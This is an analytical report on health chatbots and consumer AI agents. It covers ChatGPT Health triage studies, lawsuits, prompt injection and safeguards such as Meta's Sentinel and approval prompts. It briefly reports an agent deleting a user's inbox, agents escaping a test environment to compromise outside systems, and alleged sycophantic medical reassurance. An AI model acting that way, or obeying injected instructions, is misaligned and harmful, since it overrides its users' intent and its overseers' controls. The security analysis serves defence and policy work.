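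Woebot closed its app on 30 June 2025. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reported that Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. The company faced this problem before it began working on generative AI. That work added a second problem, because the FDA had not told developers how to test products based on language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to build something new that would avoid FDA regulation.

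This account comes from the founder of a failed product, and competition from free general chatbots may also have contributed to the closure. Joe Braidwood, co-founder of the therapy chatbot Yara AI, gave a different reason for closing his product. He wrote that AI becomes dangerous when someone in crisis reaches out to it, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). Neither closure reduced the number of people who wanted help at night. If strict rules drive out careful products but leave general ones alone, some of these people may end up with less protection.

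### How intended use decides the rules

Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA classifies software by its intended use, not its underlying technology. The agency determines that use from the product's labelling, instructions and marketing. The same language model could therefore be part of a medical device in an app advertised for detecting heart attacks, but fall outside device rules in a general assistant that a user happens to ask about chest pain.

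On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued two revised guidance documents that loosened its approach. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency did not seek public comment and describes this as unusual for such substantial changes. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the documents as a way to promote AI innovation, although neither specifically mentions AI. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* still treats them as relevant to chatbots.

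One document covers low-risk wellness products, such as fitness trackers, whose makers must avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment. The other covers software that supports clinical decisions. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* points out that some of this software falls outside device rules, but only if clinicians can review and understand its recommendations for themselves. A parent asking ChatGPT about a rash has no clinician to review the answer, so that exemption is a poor fit. The maker of a general chatbot has to rely mainly on what it says the product is for.

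Intended use is a workable test for a thermometer, which people mostly use as labeled, but it works badly for a chatbot, because people will ask it about chest pain regardless of the label. The test also gives the chatbot's maker a reason to keep disclaiming medical purposes as medical use grows.

### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January, the day after the FDA issued its guidance. Users could connect medical records and fitness apps, then ask about their own test results or prepare for an appointment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI opened it to a small group of early users and planned to expand access within weeks, but the wider release came on 23 July and covered only the United States.

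| | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | A small group, with a waiting list | Logged-in US adults, on the web and iPhone |
| Where ChatGPT could use connected records | Only in a separate health space | In any conversation, with the user's permission |
| People asking ChatGPT about health each week | Over 230 million | Over 300 million |

The separate space mainly protected privacy. Health information stayed inside it, and OpenAI did not train its main models on those conversations. These promises mattered because HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, does not cover consumer health apps, as Fortune (2026) noted. But the space could also have become a place with stricter rules for medical answers, and ChatGPT suggested moving there whenever a user raised a health question elsewhere.

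Among people with access to ChatGPT's health space, more than 70 per cent of health conversations took place outside it. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) called moving there "an unnecessary step". The company let ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, for example when suggesting a restaurant to someone on a restricted diet. ChatGPT asks permission first by default, but users can turn the requests off.

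There is a good safety argument for this change, because safeguards that apply only in a space people avoid would miss most of the conversations. But the change also removed the only boundary by which users could tell that they had moved from casual chat to something more serious.

By January, more than 260 physicians had given OpenAI feedback on over 600,000 model outputs. They also wrote the scoring rules for HealthBench, a test of qualities such as accuracy and whether answers tell people to seek medical care when they need it. Physicians then tested the product with connected health data before the July release.

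In June OpenAI reported that a panel of physicians had rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, higher on every criterion than answers by other physicians, who had unlimited time and could use the internet but not AI. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also reported that the share of health responses its monitors flagged for a possible factual problem had fallen by 71 per cent in two months.

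The 71 per cent fall in flagged responses is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not say what share of responses was flagged before or after. If monitors had flagged 1 per cent of responses before, they would now flag 0.29 per cent, or 2.9 million in every billion. ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week.

### The Mount Sinai triage study

The first outside test of ChatGPT Health appeared on 23 February, while access was still limited. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) examined triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. The team, led from the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York, wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as laboratory results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care,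 and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. Testing each of the 60 descriptions with 16 combinations of these factors produced 960 answers.

ChatGPT Health had to choose whether to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department. Three physicians set the correct answers. In clear emergencies, the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 answers (52 per cent). It also told 65 per cent of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to an emergency department.

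News reports repeated the finding that the chatbot underestimated emergencies in 52 per cent of answers, but that figure comes from only two conditions. The chatbot underestimated a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, but diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in only 5 of 32. In an extra test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it made no such mistake in 128 answers. Pooling all six conditions would give 17 per cent (33 of 192), but that average would obscure the frequent errors on asthma. No single figure describes how the chatbot handles emergencies in general.

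The researchers also found that a banner offering a crisis line appeared unpredictably. A 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills got the banner in all 16 answers when he described only his symptoms, but in none when his message also included normal laboratory results. This finding is harder to dispute than the triage figures because anyone can see whether a banner appeared.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the study's design misleading in Healthcare Brew (2026). The company told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations of several messages, and that it was still limiting access while it worked on safety. The researchers did tell the chatbot to pick one of four letters without asking questions first.

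Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this mattered. They gave the same 60 descriptions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency descriptions behind the 52 per cent, they found:

| How the researchers asked | Answers scored as not urgent enough |
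|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style of wording, answer by letter | 21% |
| Patient's own style of wording, answer in prose | 50% |

Every low-scoring prose answer advised getting care the same day, and these answers often told the patient to go to an emergency department if a symptom returned or a reading was high. The scoring placed that advice in the 24-to-48-hour category. A physician who checked a sample also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, clearly belonged in an emergency department.

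OpenAI was therefore right that the format affected the score, but in this replication prose answers scored worse than letter answers, so the format did not simply make chatbots look bad. None of these tests let the patient reply. Advice to check your ketones, and to go to hospital if they are high or you can't check, is sensible for someone who understands it and acts that night, but someone who goes to bed instead may be in danger.

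Newer models appear to do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4 of 50 answers about high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The cases differed from Mount Sinai's, so the figures are not directly comparable. With only 50 answers, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could plausibly be between about 2 and 19 per cent.

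### When members of the public ask

Triage tests give the chatbot a tidy description written by a doctor. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom had to describe the problem themselves. Each read one or two of ten medical scenarios, then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search.

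The models named a relevant condition almost every time when they were given the whole scenario. People who used the models to reach their own answers named one much less often.

| Stage | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a person | about 69% |
| The person's final answer | under 34.5% |

Accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points while people were explaining the problem. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Accuracy fell by at least as much again between the conversation and the user's final answer. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions on average, only a third of which were correct, and users were barely better than chance at choosing the correct ones. At most about half of the people whose chatbot mentioned a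 relevant condition named one in their final answer.

People using chatbots also chose the right course of action less than 44.2 per cent of the time. This was no better than people without a chatbot, who were more likely to name a relevant condition. The chatbots alone chose correctly in only 56.3 per cent of cases. Small differences in wording could greatly change their advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, and a chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

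An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had retired the model in the study and that newer models were much better at health questions, according to *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. The newer models were also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. A chatbot that asks when a headache started should be less likely to miss a bleed, but asking more questions would not necessarily help people recognise and follow the right advice.

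Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. This is a problem for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which partly rely on simulated users in their safety tests.

A narrower task may suit lay users better. Google invited 5,960 American adults to a study comparing a chatbot given minimal instructions with two that led people through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and people who had them more often felt prepared immediately afterwards. The study did not measure what happened at the appointment.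 The structured versions resemble the topic limits that OpenAI once imposed on its customers.

### Better diagnosis than doctors

The best diagnostic results look very different from these findings. In June 2025 Microsoft described MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several language models and can ask questions and order virtual tests before making a diagnosis. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85 per cent of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

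The physicians were at a disadvantage. All 21 were generalists who had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out. Microsoft also acknowledged using curated case records instead of live patients, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare*. A study by researchers from Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, published in *Science* in April 2026, came closer to ordinary practice. It found that an AI model diagnosed patients from real hospital records better than doctors did, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

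These systems are good at diagnosis, and the experiment with members of the public does not contradict that. MAI-DxO gets usable answers about symptoms from a simulated patient and can order scans, but a parent at home may not know which symptom matters and cannot order a scan. Even when the diagnosis is right, the system still has to get a frightened person to act on it.

Diagnosis and triage are different tasks. In the Mount Sinai study, ChatGPT Health sometimes recognised ketoacidosis but called it early or mild and unsafely told the patient to see a doctor in the next day or two. A chatbot can also give safe advice without a correct diagnosis, because crushing chest pain calls for an ambulance whatever the cause.

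Overall accuracy can hide the worst mistakes when emergencies are rare. If one person in 100 who asks about a symptom needs an ambulance, a chatbot that tells everyone to stay at home will be right 99 per cent of the time. Sending everyone to hospital would catch every emergency but waste 99 visits for each one needed. A safe chatbot has to limit both kinds of error, and its developer has to decide how many needless visits to accept for each emergency caught. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) identifies several other measurable risks of patient triage tools, including poor communication, overreliance, and uncertainty about when a clinician should step in.

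### Lawsuits over health advice

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 22 July 2026, the day before the company widened access to its health features. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a near-fatal pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and putting engagement and profit ahead of safety. OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT to replace medical professionals.

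David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, has also sued. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, gave him dosing instructions, and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. He was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he started consulting it. If his account is accurate, the reassurance would be a serious example of sycophancy.

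These are allegations. Even if the advice was bad, Winters would have to persuade a court that he would have sought help sooner without it. His case could still address a question that the Walters and Air Canada decisions left open, which is who is responsible when someone follows a chatbot's medical advice despite a general warning. OpenAI's best defence is its statement of what ChatGPT is for, but that defence becomes weaker as the company connects the product to medical records and advertises how well it recognises urgent cases.

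### People without a doctor

Many people ask a chatbot about a symptom when they have nobody better to ask. According to OpenAI figures reported by Digital Health Insights, 70 per cent of health chats happen outside clinic hours, and people in places far from a hospital send about 580,000 health messages a week. Girish Nadkarni, the senior researcher on the Mount Sinai study, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited.

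As with loneliness, the useful comparison is with what these people would have done without the chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people have an emergency and no doctor to ask, a chatbot tells half of them to go to hospital, and everyone follows its advice. If only 400 would have gone anyway, the chatbot gets another 100 people to hospital, even though it fails 500. If 600 would have gone, it keeps 100 people away. The Mount Sinai study did not measure what patients would have done alone, so its figures don't show which case applies.

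Bean and colleagues compared people who used chatbots with people who did not, and found no detectable difference in how good their chosen courses of action were. Participants had ordinary internet access and were considering someone else's invented symptoms, and the models tested are now old. The result is a reason to doubt large claims of benefit from those models, but it is weak evidence about how a late-2026 model would affect a woman with chest pain who lives two hours from a hospital.

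The benefit also depends on the question. Someone who wants to understand a laboratory report can learn a great deal from a chatbot's explanation and check it later with a nurse. Advice to see a doctor within 48 hours is much less useful to someone who cannot get an appointment for a month. A chatbot could help that person more by explaining which symptoms mean they should go to an emergency department.

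### Which launch norms survived

OpenAI tightened its release process for its health product. It employed doctors to write tests, limited access for six months instead of the few weeks it had planned, and asked for permission before using medical records. ChatGPT's launch in 2022 had no comparable trial period, and OpenAI did not intend it as a medical service. The company has not said whether it extended the health trial because of safety findings or because redesigning the product took that long.

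In July OpenAI repeated its general warning almost unchanged, saying that ChatGPT "can still make mistakes" and encouraging people to verify important information. Explicit medical disclaimers in chatbots' answers, however, had become rarer. OpenAI also continued to decide for itself when a product was good enough to release. The two announcements of its health product describe extensive testing but give no rate of missed emergencies that would have delayed a release.

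Woebot's change of direction suggests that present incentives sustain much of this. Woebot developed its habits in clinical trials, not from the chatbot launches of 2022, yet its remaining team also chose to avoid the FDA once it faced the same costs as other companies.

Users' habits are better evidence of path dependence. By the time OpenAI built a separate place for health questions, people had spent three years asking them in the main chat, and most kept doing so. OpenAI then rebuilt the product around that habit. Convenience could explain some of this, since people might also have ignored a separate space in a brand-new product.

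Bean and colleagues recommended in February that developers test health chatbots with a diverse range of real users before releasing them to the public. OpenAI's July announcement describes physicians' tests of the answers and early users' feedback on convenience, but it reports no trial of whether people without medical training made better decisions with the product than without it.

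## Agents that act on a user's behalf

When a chatbot tells someone the wrong dose of a drug, that person still has to take it before any harm follows. An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. It removes this chance to stop because it can send an email, delete a file or pay a bill itself, and the user may find out only afterwards.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox. Inexperience is a poor explanation, because her job is to make AI systems do what people intend.

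How much an agent's mistake matters depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. A confidential message sent to the wrong client is hard to undo, but purchases may be easier to reverse than they seem. PPC Land reports that Meta's agent Muse can pay through Stripe's payment service Link, which covers lost or damaged items and offers free returns.

That client has also not seen a warning or agreed to any terms, so the standing notice under a chatbot's text box does not protect them. Barkett and colleagues cite a more serious case, from OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that were being evaluated, and were not working for customers, escaped from their test environment and compromised an outside organisation's live systems.

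Some businesses have shut agents out. The restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

### How errors compound

An agent may need dozens of steps to finish one task. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

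| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

An agent can complete a 50-step task without error 99 times in 100 only if it makes no more than about one mistake in 5,000 steps. A company that accepts one wrong chatbot answer in a hundred would therefore need an error rate per step about fifty times lower for its agent to be as reliable over the whole task.

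This arithmetic is too pessimistic about agents that notice their mistakes and try again. An agent that makes an error in one step in a hundred but corrects nine out of ten of those errors gets the results in the 99.9 per cent row. But it can't take back a sent message, and some errors carry over into later steps. If an agent misreads the date of a conference at step 3, it may book the flight, reserve the hotel and notify colleagues for the wrong week, even if it makes no further mistakes.

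In most steps of a typical task, the agent only reads or drafts something. If five of the 50 steps are irreversible, the chance of a mistake in at least one of them is about 5 per cent, against 39 per cent for the whole task. Asking the user to approve those five is a sensible use of their attention, provided the approval screen shows what they need to know. A traveller who sees only "Book flight, $420?" will not notice that the flight is for the wrong week.

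### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Attackers can also make agents misbehave through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in a web page, email or document and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. This works because a language model receives both the user's request and the material it reads as text, and can't always tell which instructions it should follow. An injected instruction may lead a chatbot to write a misleading summary, but an agent with access to someone's accounts may use that access to carry out the instruction.

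OpenAI acknowledged the danger of its early agents when it released them. Operator, which used a web browser on the user's behalf, came out as a research preview in January 2025. According to Futurism, OpenAI said Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code, and access to sources such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the agent as building on Operator's controls and adding further safeguards.

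Sam Altman said that even with "a lot of safeguards and warnings", some risks were unpredictable, and he advised people not to use the agent for important tasks or with much personal information. He gave the example, reported by The Decoder, of a user who tells the agent to deal with their email and take whatever action is needed. A malicious message could then trick the agent into exposing the user's data.

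This was a far more useful warning than "ChatGPT can make mistakes", because it named the danger and a situation to avoid, but it still left the decision to the user. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* makes the same criticism of OpenAI's wider approach. The company required confirmation before consequential actions and ran the agent on an isolated machine, but left users to weigh the trade-offs when choosing what information to give it. Users who doubt a chatbot's answer about a dose can look it up, but checking 40 web pages for hidden instructions before an agent reads them would mean doing the agent's work.

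### Protection in late 2026

Developers had not solved the problem of securing agents by the middle of 2026. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, published that June by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, describes agents as advancing rapidly while security solutions "strive to keep pace". It recommends protections at several levels, from the model itself to the tools it can use, and lists open technical problems.

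Protections designed to recognise attacks are valuable but less reliable against a persistent attacker. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Other protections limit what an agent can do even if nobody recognises the attack. Before an agent automatically opens a link, OpenAI checks whether an independent crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. If not, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. This makes it harder for an attacker to extract someone's data with a specially made link, however convincing the accompanying text is, but it does not establish that the site is trustworthy.

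Meta calls prompt injection a "known risk" and applies its Agents Rule of Two. An agent is most dangerous when it reads material from outsiders, has access to private data or sensitive systems, and can change things or send information out. The rule lets an unsupervised agent have any two of these properties, but not all three.

A personal agent needs all three to be very useful. An agent that answers someone's email, for example, reads what strangers write, knows private facts about the user and sends messages. Under Meta's rule, such an agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check, so its safety depends heavily on what its makers let it do without asking.

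### What Dots and Muse do without asking

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, three weeks later for subscribers to its more expensive plans. Both companies ask users to connect their accounts and let the agent work in the background.

| | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Its own cloud computer and browser | A separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a browser the user can watch |
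| What it can do unasked | Read connected apps, using read-only tools | Lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised |
| What needs approval | Every purchase, with a security check | Sensitive actions, such as sending mail or buying something |
| How it pays | A token in place of the card details | A card number that works once |

A Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and between conversations it looks through the ones its user has connected. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's example of an early tester whose Dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, describes the work Dots do between conversations as read-only. A hidden instruction in an email that a Dot reads during this work therefore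 can't make it send anything through the connected apps, but it might still influence what the Dot later suggests.

A Dot, OpenAI's AI agent, must pass a "separate check" before it acts, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026). Users can also write their own rules. The strictest control is on spending. In November OpenAI added a wallet, where users review the items and the total, choose a card and approve the purchase, for example with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

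Muse relies more visibly on a second system, Sentinel. Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user, so an attacker who deceived Muse would still have to get the action past Sentinel. According to Gear Live (2026), Sentinel runs on the same machine as Muse but separately from it, Muse can't see the user's passwords or payment details, and Meta keeps an audit trail of Muse's actions.

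Sentinel's protection depends on the permissions a user has granted. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), it checks whether an existing policy authorises an action and prompts the user only if none does. Users can limit a permission to a single task, service, transaction or period. But a user who has given Muse standing permission to answer all work email may get no prompt before it sends a harmful reply.

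These checks also do little to protect users from the company that runs them. Meta vice president David Singleton told Wired that Meta's policies forbid it to look inside a user's virtual machine, but that it technically could. Meta plans a version that would prevent such access. In the meantime, Meta can use what people ask its models unless they opt out.

OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December, two months after the limited launch. Altman had said that the limited launch would help OpenAI and its users learn how people used the agents, which is the usual argument for iterative deployment. He also said that Dots needed a lot of computing power. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI credited greater efficiency for the wider access. OpenAI may also have had good safety results, but computing demands seem to have set at least part of the timetable.

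OpenAI launched Dots on GPT-6 Astra, a model already in use, less than a day after delaying the newer GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*.

### When people stop reading the prompts

An approval prompt protects a user only if the user reads it. Meta's executives told Axios that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve by reflex, which is why Muse lets some tasks proceed without approval.

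OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. It has to ask before doing anything outside those limits. OpenAI reported that it sent 720 such requests, which would have interrupted users, to an automated reviewer instead. The reviewer rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped for the user in the other three.

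A person spending ten seconds on each of those 720 prompts would have needed two hours. If the reviewer's decisions were all correct, someone who approved everything without looking would have been right 99 per cent of the time but would have let through every request that should have been refused. The figures do not include the reviewer's accuracy or how often people approve such requests themselves. OpenAI also cautions that the ratio depends on the kind of work and the settings.

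OpenAI argues that frequent approval prompts make people less safe, because frustrated users switch Codex to full access, which removes the restrictions. That is a persuasive reason to replace most prompts with an automated check. But an attacker might learn to deceive the check that replaces a bored human reviewer, and a user who sees three prompts instead of 720 may assume that the other 717 actions were safe.

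The same pressure is visible in the settings for apps connected to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels:

- ChatGPT asks before reading or changing anything.
- It reads freely but asks before making changes.
- It also takes low-risk actions without asking.
- It takes any supported action without asking, which OpenAI labels an elevated risk.

OpenAI treats an action as riskier if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Its examples include sending an email, deleting a file and buying something. The most permissive setting is missing from the standard account-wide menu, although users may find it for an individual app. Some approval prompts include an "Always allow" button, which lets people stop all further prompts just when one has interrupted them. OpenAI withholds that button for actions that need extra safety review,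 and may refuse a sensitive action whatever the user has chosen.

### Rehberger's charge

In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies releasing agents with a known, unsolved weakness were repeating the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. In a passage quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), he says that a model won't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved, yet companies increasingly let its output trigger consequential actions. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, he argues, companies relax or drop human oversight on the grounds that "it worked last time", and so confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

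Willison had a related worry. Without a headline-grabbing case in which prompt injection caused real economic harm, he wondered whether anyone would care.

The concept suits agents better than it suits chatbots' casual answers about medicine, because agents had an existing standard to depart from. Long before these agents existed, security engineers tried to give each program only the access it needed and to keep a stranger's input from triggering a privileged action. An automatic summary on daily.dev of Rehberger's essay lists minimal access, isolation and human oversight among the controls he thinks companies are bypassing. According to the summary, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all acknowledged the weaknesses but still release such systems under competitive pressure.

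Companies did more than carry their old habits into a riskier product. They warned users about agents, as ChatGPT's launch had done in 2022, but they also introduced new safeguards by requiring confirmation for important actions and running agents on isolated machines.

The warnings are the weakest part of that reply, since NASA had also documented the O-ring damage and kept flying. Isolation is stronger because it works whether or not the user is paying attention, but it mainly contains damage to the agent's own machine. It does not protect a connected email account from an agent that is allowed to use it.

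OpenAI's record since 2025 gives some support to each side. The approval step for orders in Operator became a security check for every purchase in 2026. That step would have been an obvious one to drop if years without a disaster had made the company careless about purchases. But OpenAI also came to encourage much broader use. In July 2025, Altman advised people to keep important tasks and personal information away from ChatGPT agent. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presented "always-on agents built to handle everything".

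Better protection could justify that change. OpenAI had added safeguards, such as the read-only limit, and its newer models may be harder to deceive. To tell whether the change reflects better protection or looser standards, outsiders would need to know how often attacks still succeed against the finished product and how that rate has changed since Altman's warning. A long period without complaints would not be enough to show that protection had improved.

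OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchases over time, and it has a commercial reason to want this. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them to research products and decide what to buy. The wallet will provide a clear test of Rehberger's view, which will have been right if OpenAI relaxes the check simply because no scandal has occurred, rather than because it has learned from experience by measuring how often the check stops a wrong purchase.

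### What makers publish

Both companies explained their safeguards on the day they launched their agents, Meta in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, whereas Google did so for Gemini 2.5 Pro after a 22-day delay. OpenAI says it runs persistent agents such as OpenClaw internally in a sandbox, gives them their own identities, automatically reviews their actions and monitors them. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home would have to set up these safeguards themselves.

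Experts can use a description of an agent's safeguards to look for gaps, but customers can't judge from it how well the safeguards work. For that, they would need to know what share of attacks succeed, what share of tasks end in an irreversible mistake, and how often users refuse a request when they should.

### Makers without a chatbot past

Salesforce made its name selling business software, yet its programming agent offers much the same choices as OpenAI's products. This suggests that the norms for agents may not have come from the chatbot launches of 2022, since companies with different histories would then be expected to have different norms. According to Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety*, users can have the agent ask every time, let it read and run approved commands without asking, or choose "Bypass (trust all)", which removes every confirmation and comes with the advice "Use with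 caution". Salesforce recommends starting with the middle option.

Salesforce may have copied its rivals, so this resemblance is not conclusive. But the bypass also has an immediate explanation, which is that programmers dislike interruptions, regardless of what their supplier sold in 2022. OpenClaw is further evidence against inheritance, because it began as an independent developer's project rather than a chatbot company's product, and this did not make Yue's inbox any safer.

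Notion, which sells software for shared notes and documents, chose a stricter default. Its custom agents start with no permission to read, write or interact with anything, and the customer adds what they need. Notion presents this as a deliberate contrast with personal assistants that start with broad access and depend on the model remembering its safety instructions. Long-running agents compress their records of earlier work and can lose an instruction such as "ask before deleting" in the process. If that happens, an agent that was never given permission to delete files still can't delete them.

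Notion's past may have shaped that choice, since the company says it reused permission controls it had built for customers over many years. That account is partly advertising, though. Notion's customers also differ from Meta's. An office manager who buys software for 500 people has to answer for what the software does with their files, and can switch to another vendor.

OpenAI's products allow a better comparison because they share the same company history. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that agents for organisations need human approval by default before they change anything, although their builders can adjust this. In workplaces that manage their employees' accounts, OpenAI also withholds the "Always allow" button that it offers to some individual users. OpenAI thus sets tighter limits where an administrator is responsible for the result, and current incentives explain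 that difference better than habits left over from ChatGPT's launch.

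## Whether the norms can be reset

A reset is the deliberate replacement of an established safety norm with a stricter one suited to the new use. A law or a court might be able to force one, if answering to an administrator is enough to make OpenAI tighten its rules for agents. Whether the stricter norm would last once the pressure eased depends on why companies keep the looser one now.

### Two games between rivals

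Suppose two rival companies each choose between a lax safety norm and a strict one. The invented payoffs below stand for everything a company cares about, including profit, reputation and legal risk.

| Situation | Company's payoff, first game | Company's payoff, second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies are lax | 2 | 2 |
| It is strict and its rival is lax | 1 | 1 |
| It is lax and its rival is strict | 4 | 3 |
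| Both companies are strict | 3 | 4 |

In the first game, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, a company always does better by being lax. It gets 2 instead of 1 if its rival is lax, and 4 instead of 3 if its rival is strict. Both therefore stay lax and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were strict. Since being lax always gains a company exactly 1, any penalty above 1 for laxity would make both strict, but they would become lax again as soon as the penalty ended.

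The payoffs in the second game, a stag hunt, differ from those in the first only when the rival is strict. A company then prefers to be strict too, perhaps because customers have come to expect care and avoid a firm that doesn't offer it. If a company thinks its rival will be strict with probability *p*, it expects 1 + 3*p* from being strict and 2 + *p* from being lax, so it does better by being strict when *p* is above one half. A temporary penalty of half a point for being lax would lower that threshold to one quarter. One coordinated push could move both companies, and the strict norm would hold after the push ended.

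The two games model the two sides of the dispute between present incentives and path dependence. In the first, the industry would end up lax however it began. In the second, two industries with identical incentives could settle on different norms because they started differently, and the lax one would be stuck for the same reason that typewriter makers were stuck with QWERTY.

Real companies interact repeatedly, which makes the difference less clear. Suppose that in the first game each company stays strict until it sees the other being lax, and is then lax permanently. A company that cheats gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so it will stay strict if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. But this works only if rivals can see each other's laxity, which is one reason to make companies publish their test results.

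### A pledge that Anthropic dropped

Tightening norms unilaterally is a mistake in both games, and Anthropic used much the same reasoning when it withdrew a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks published in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic had promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

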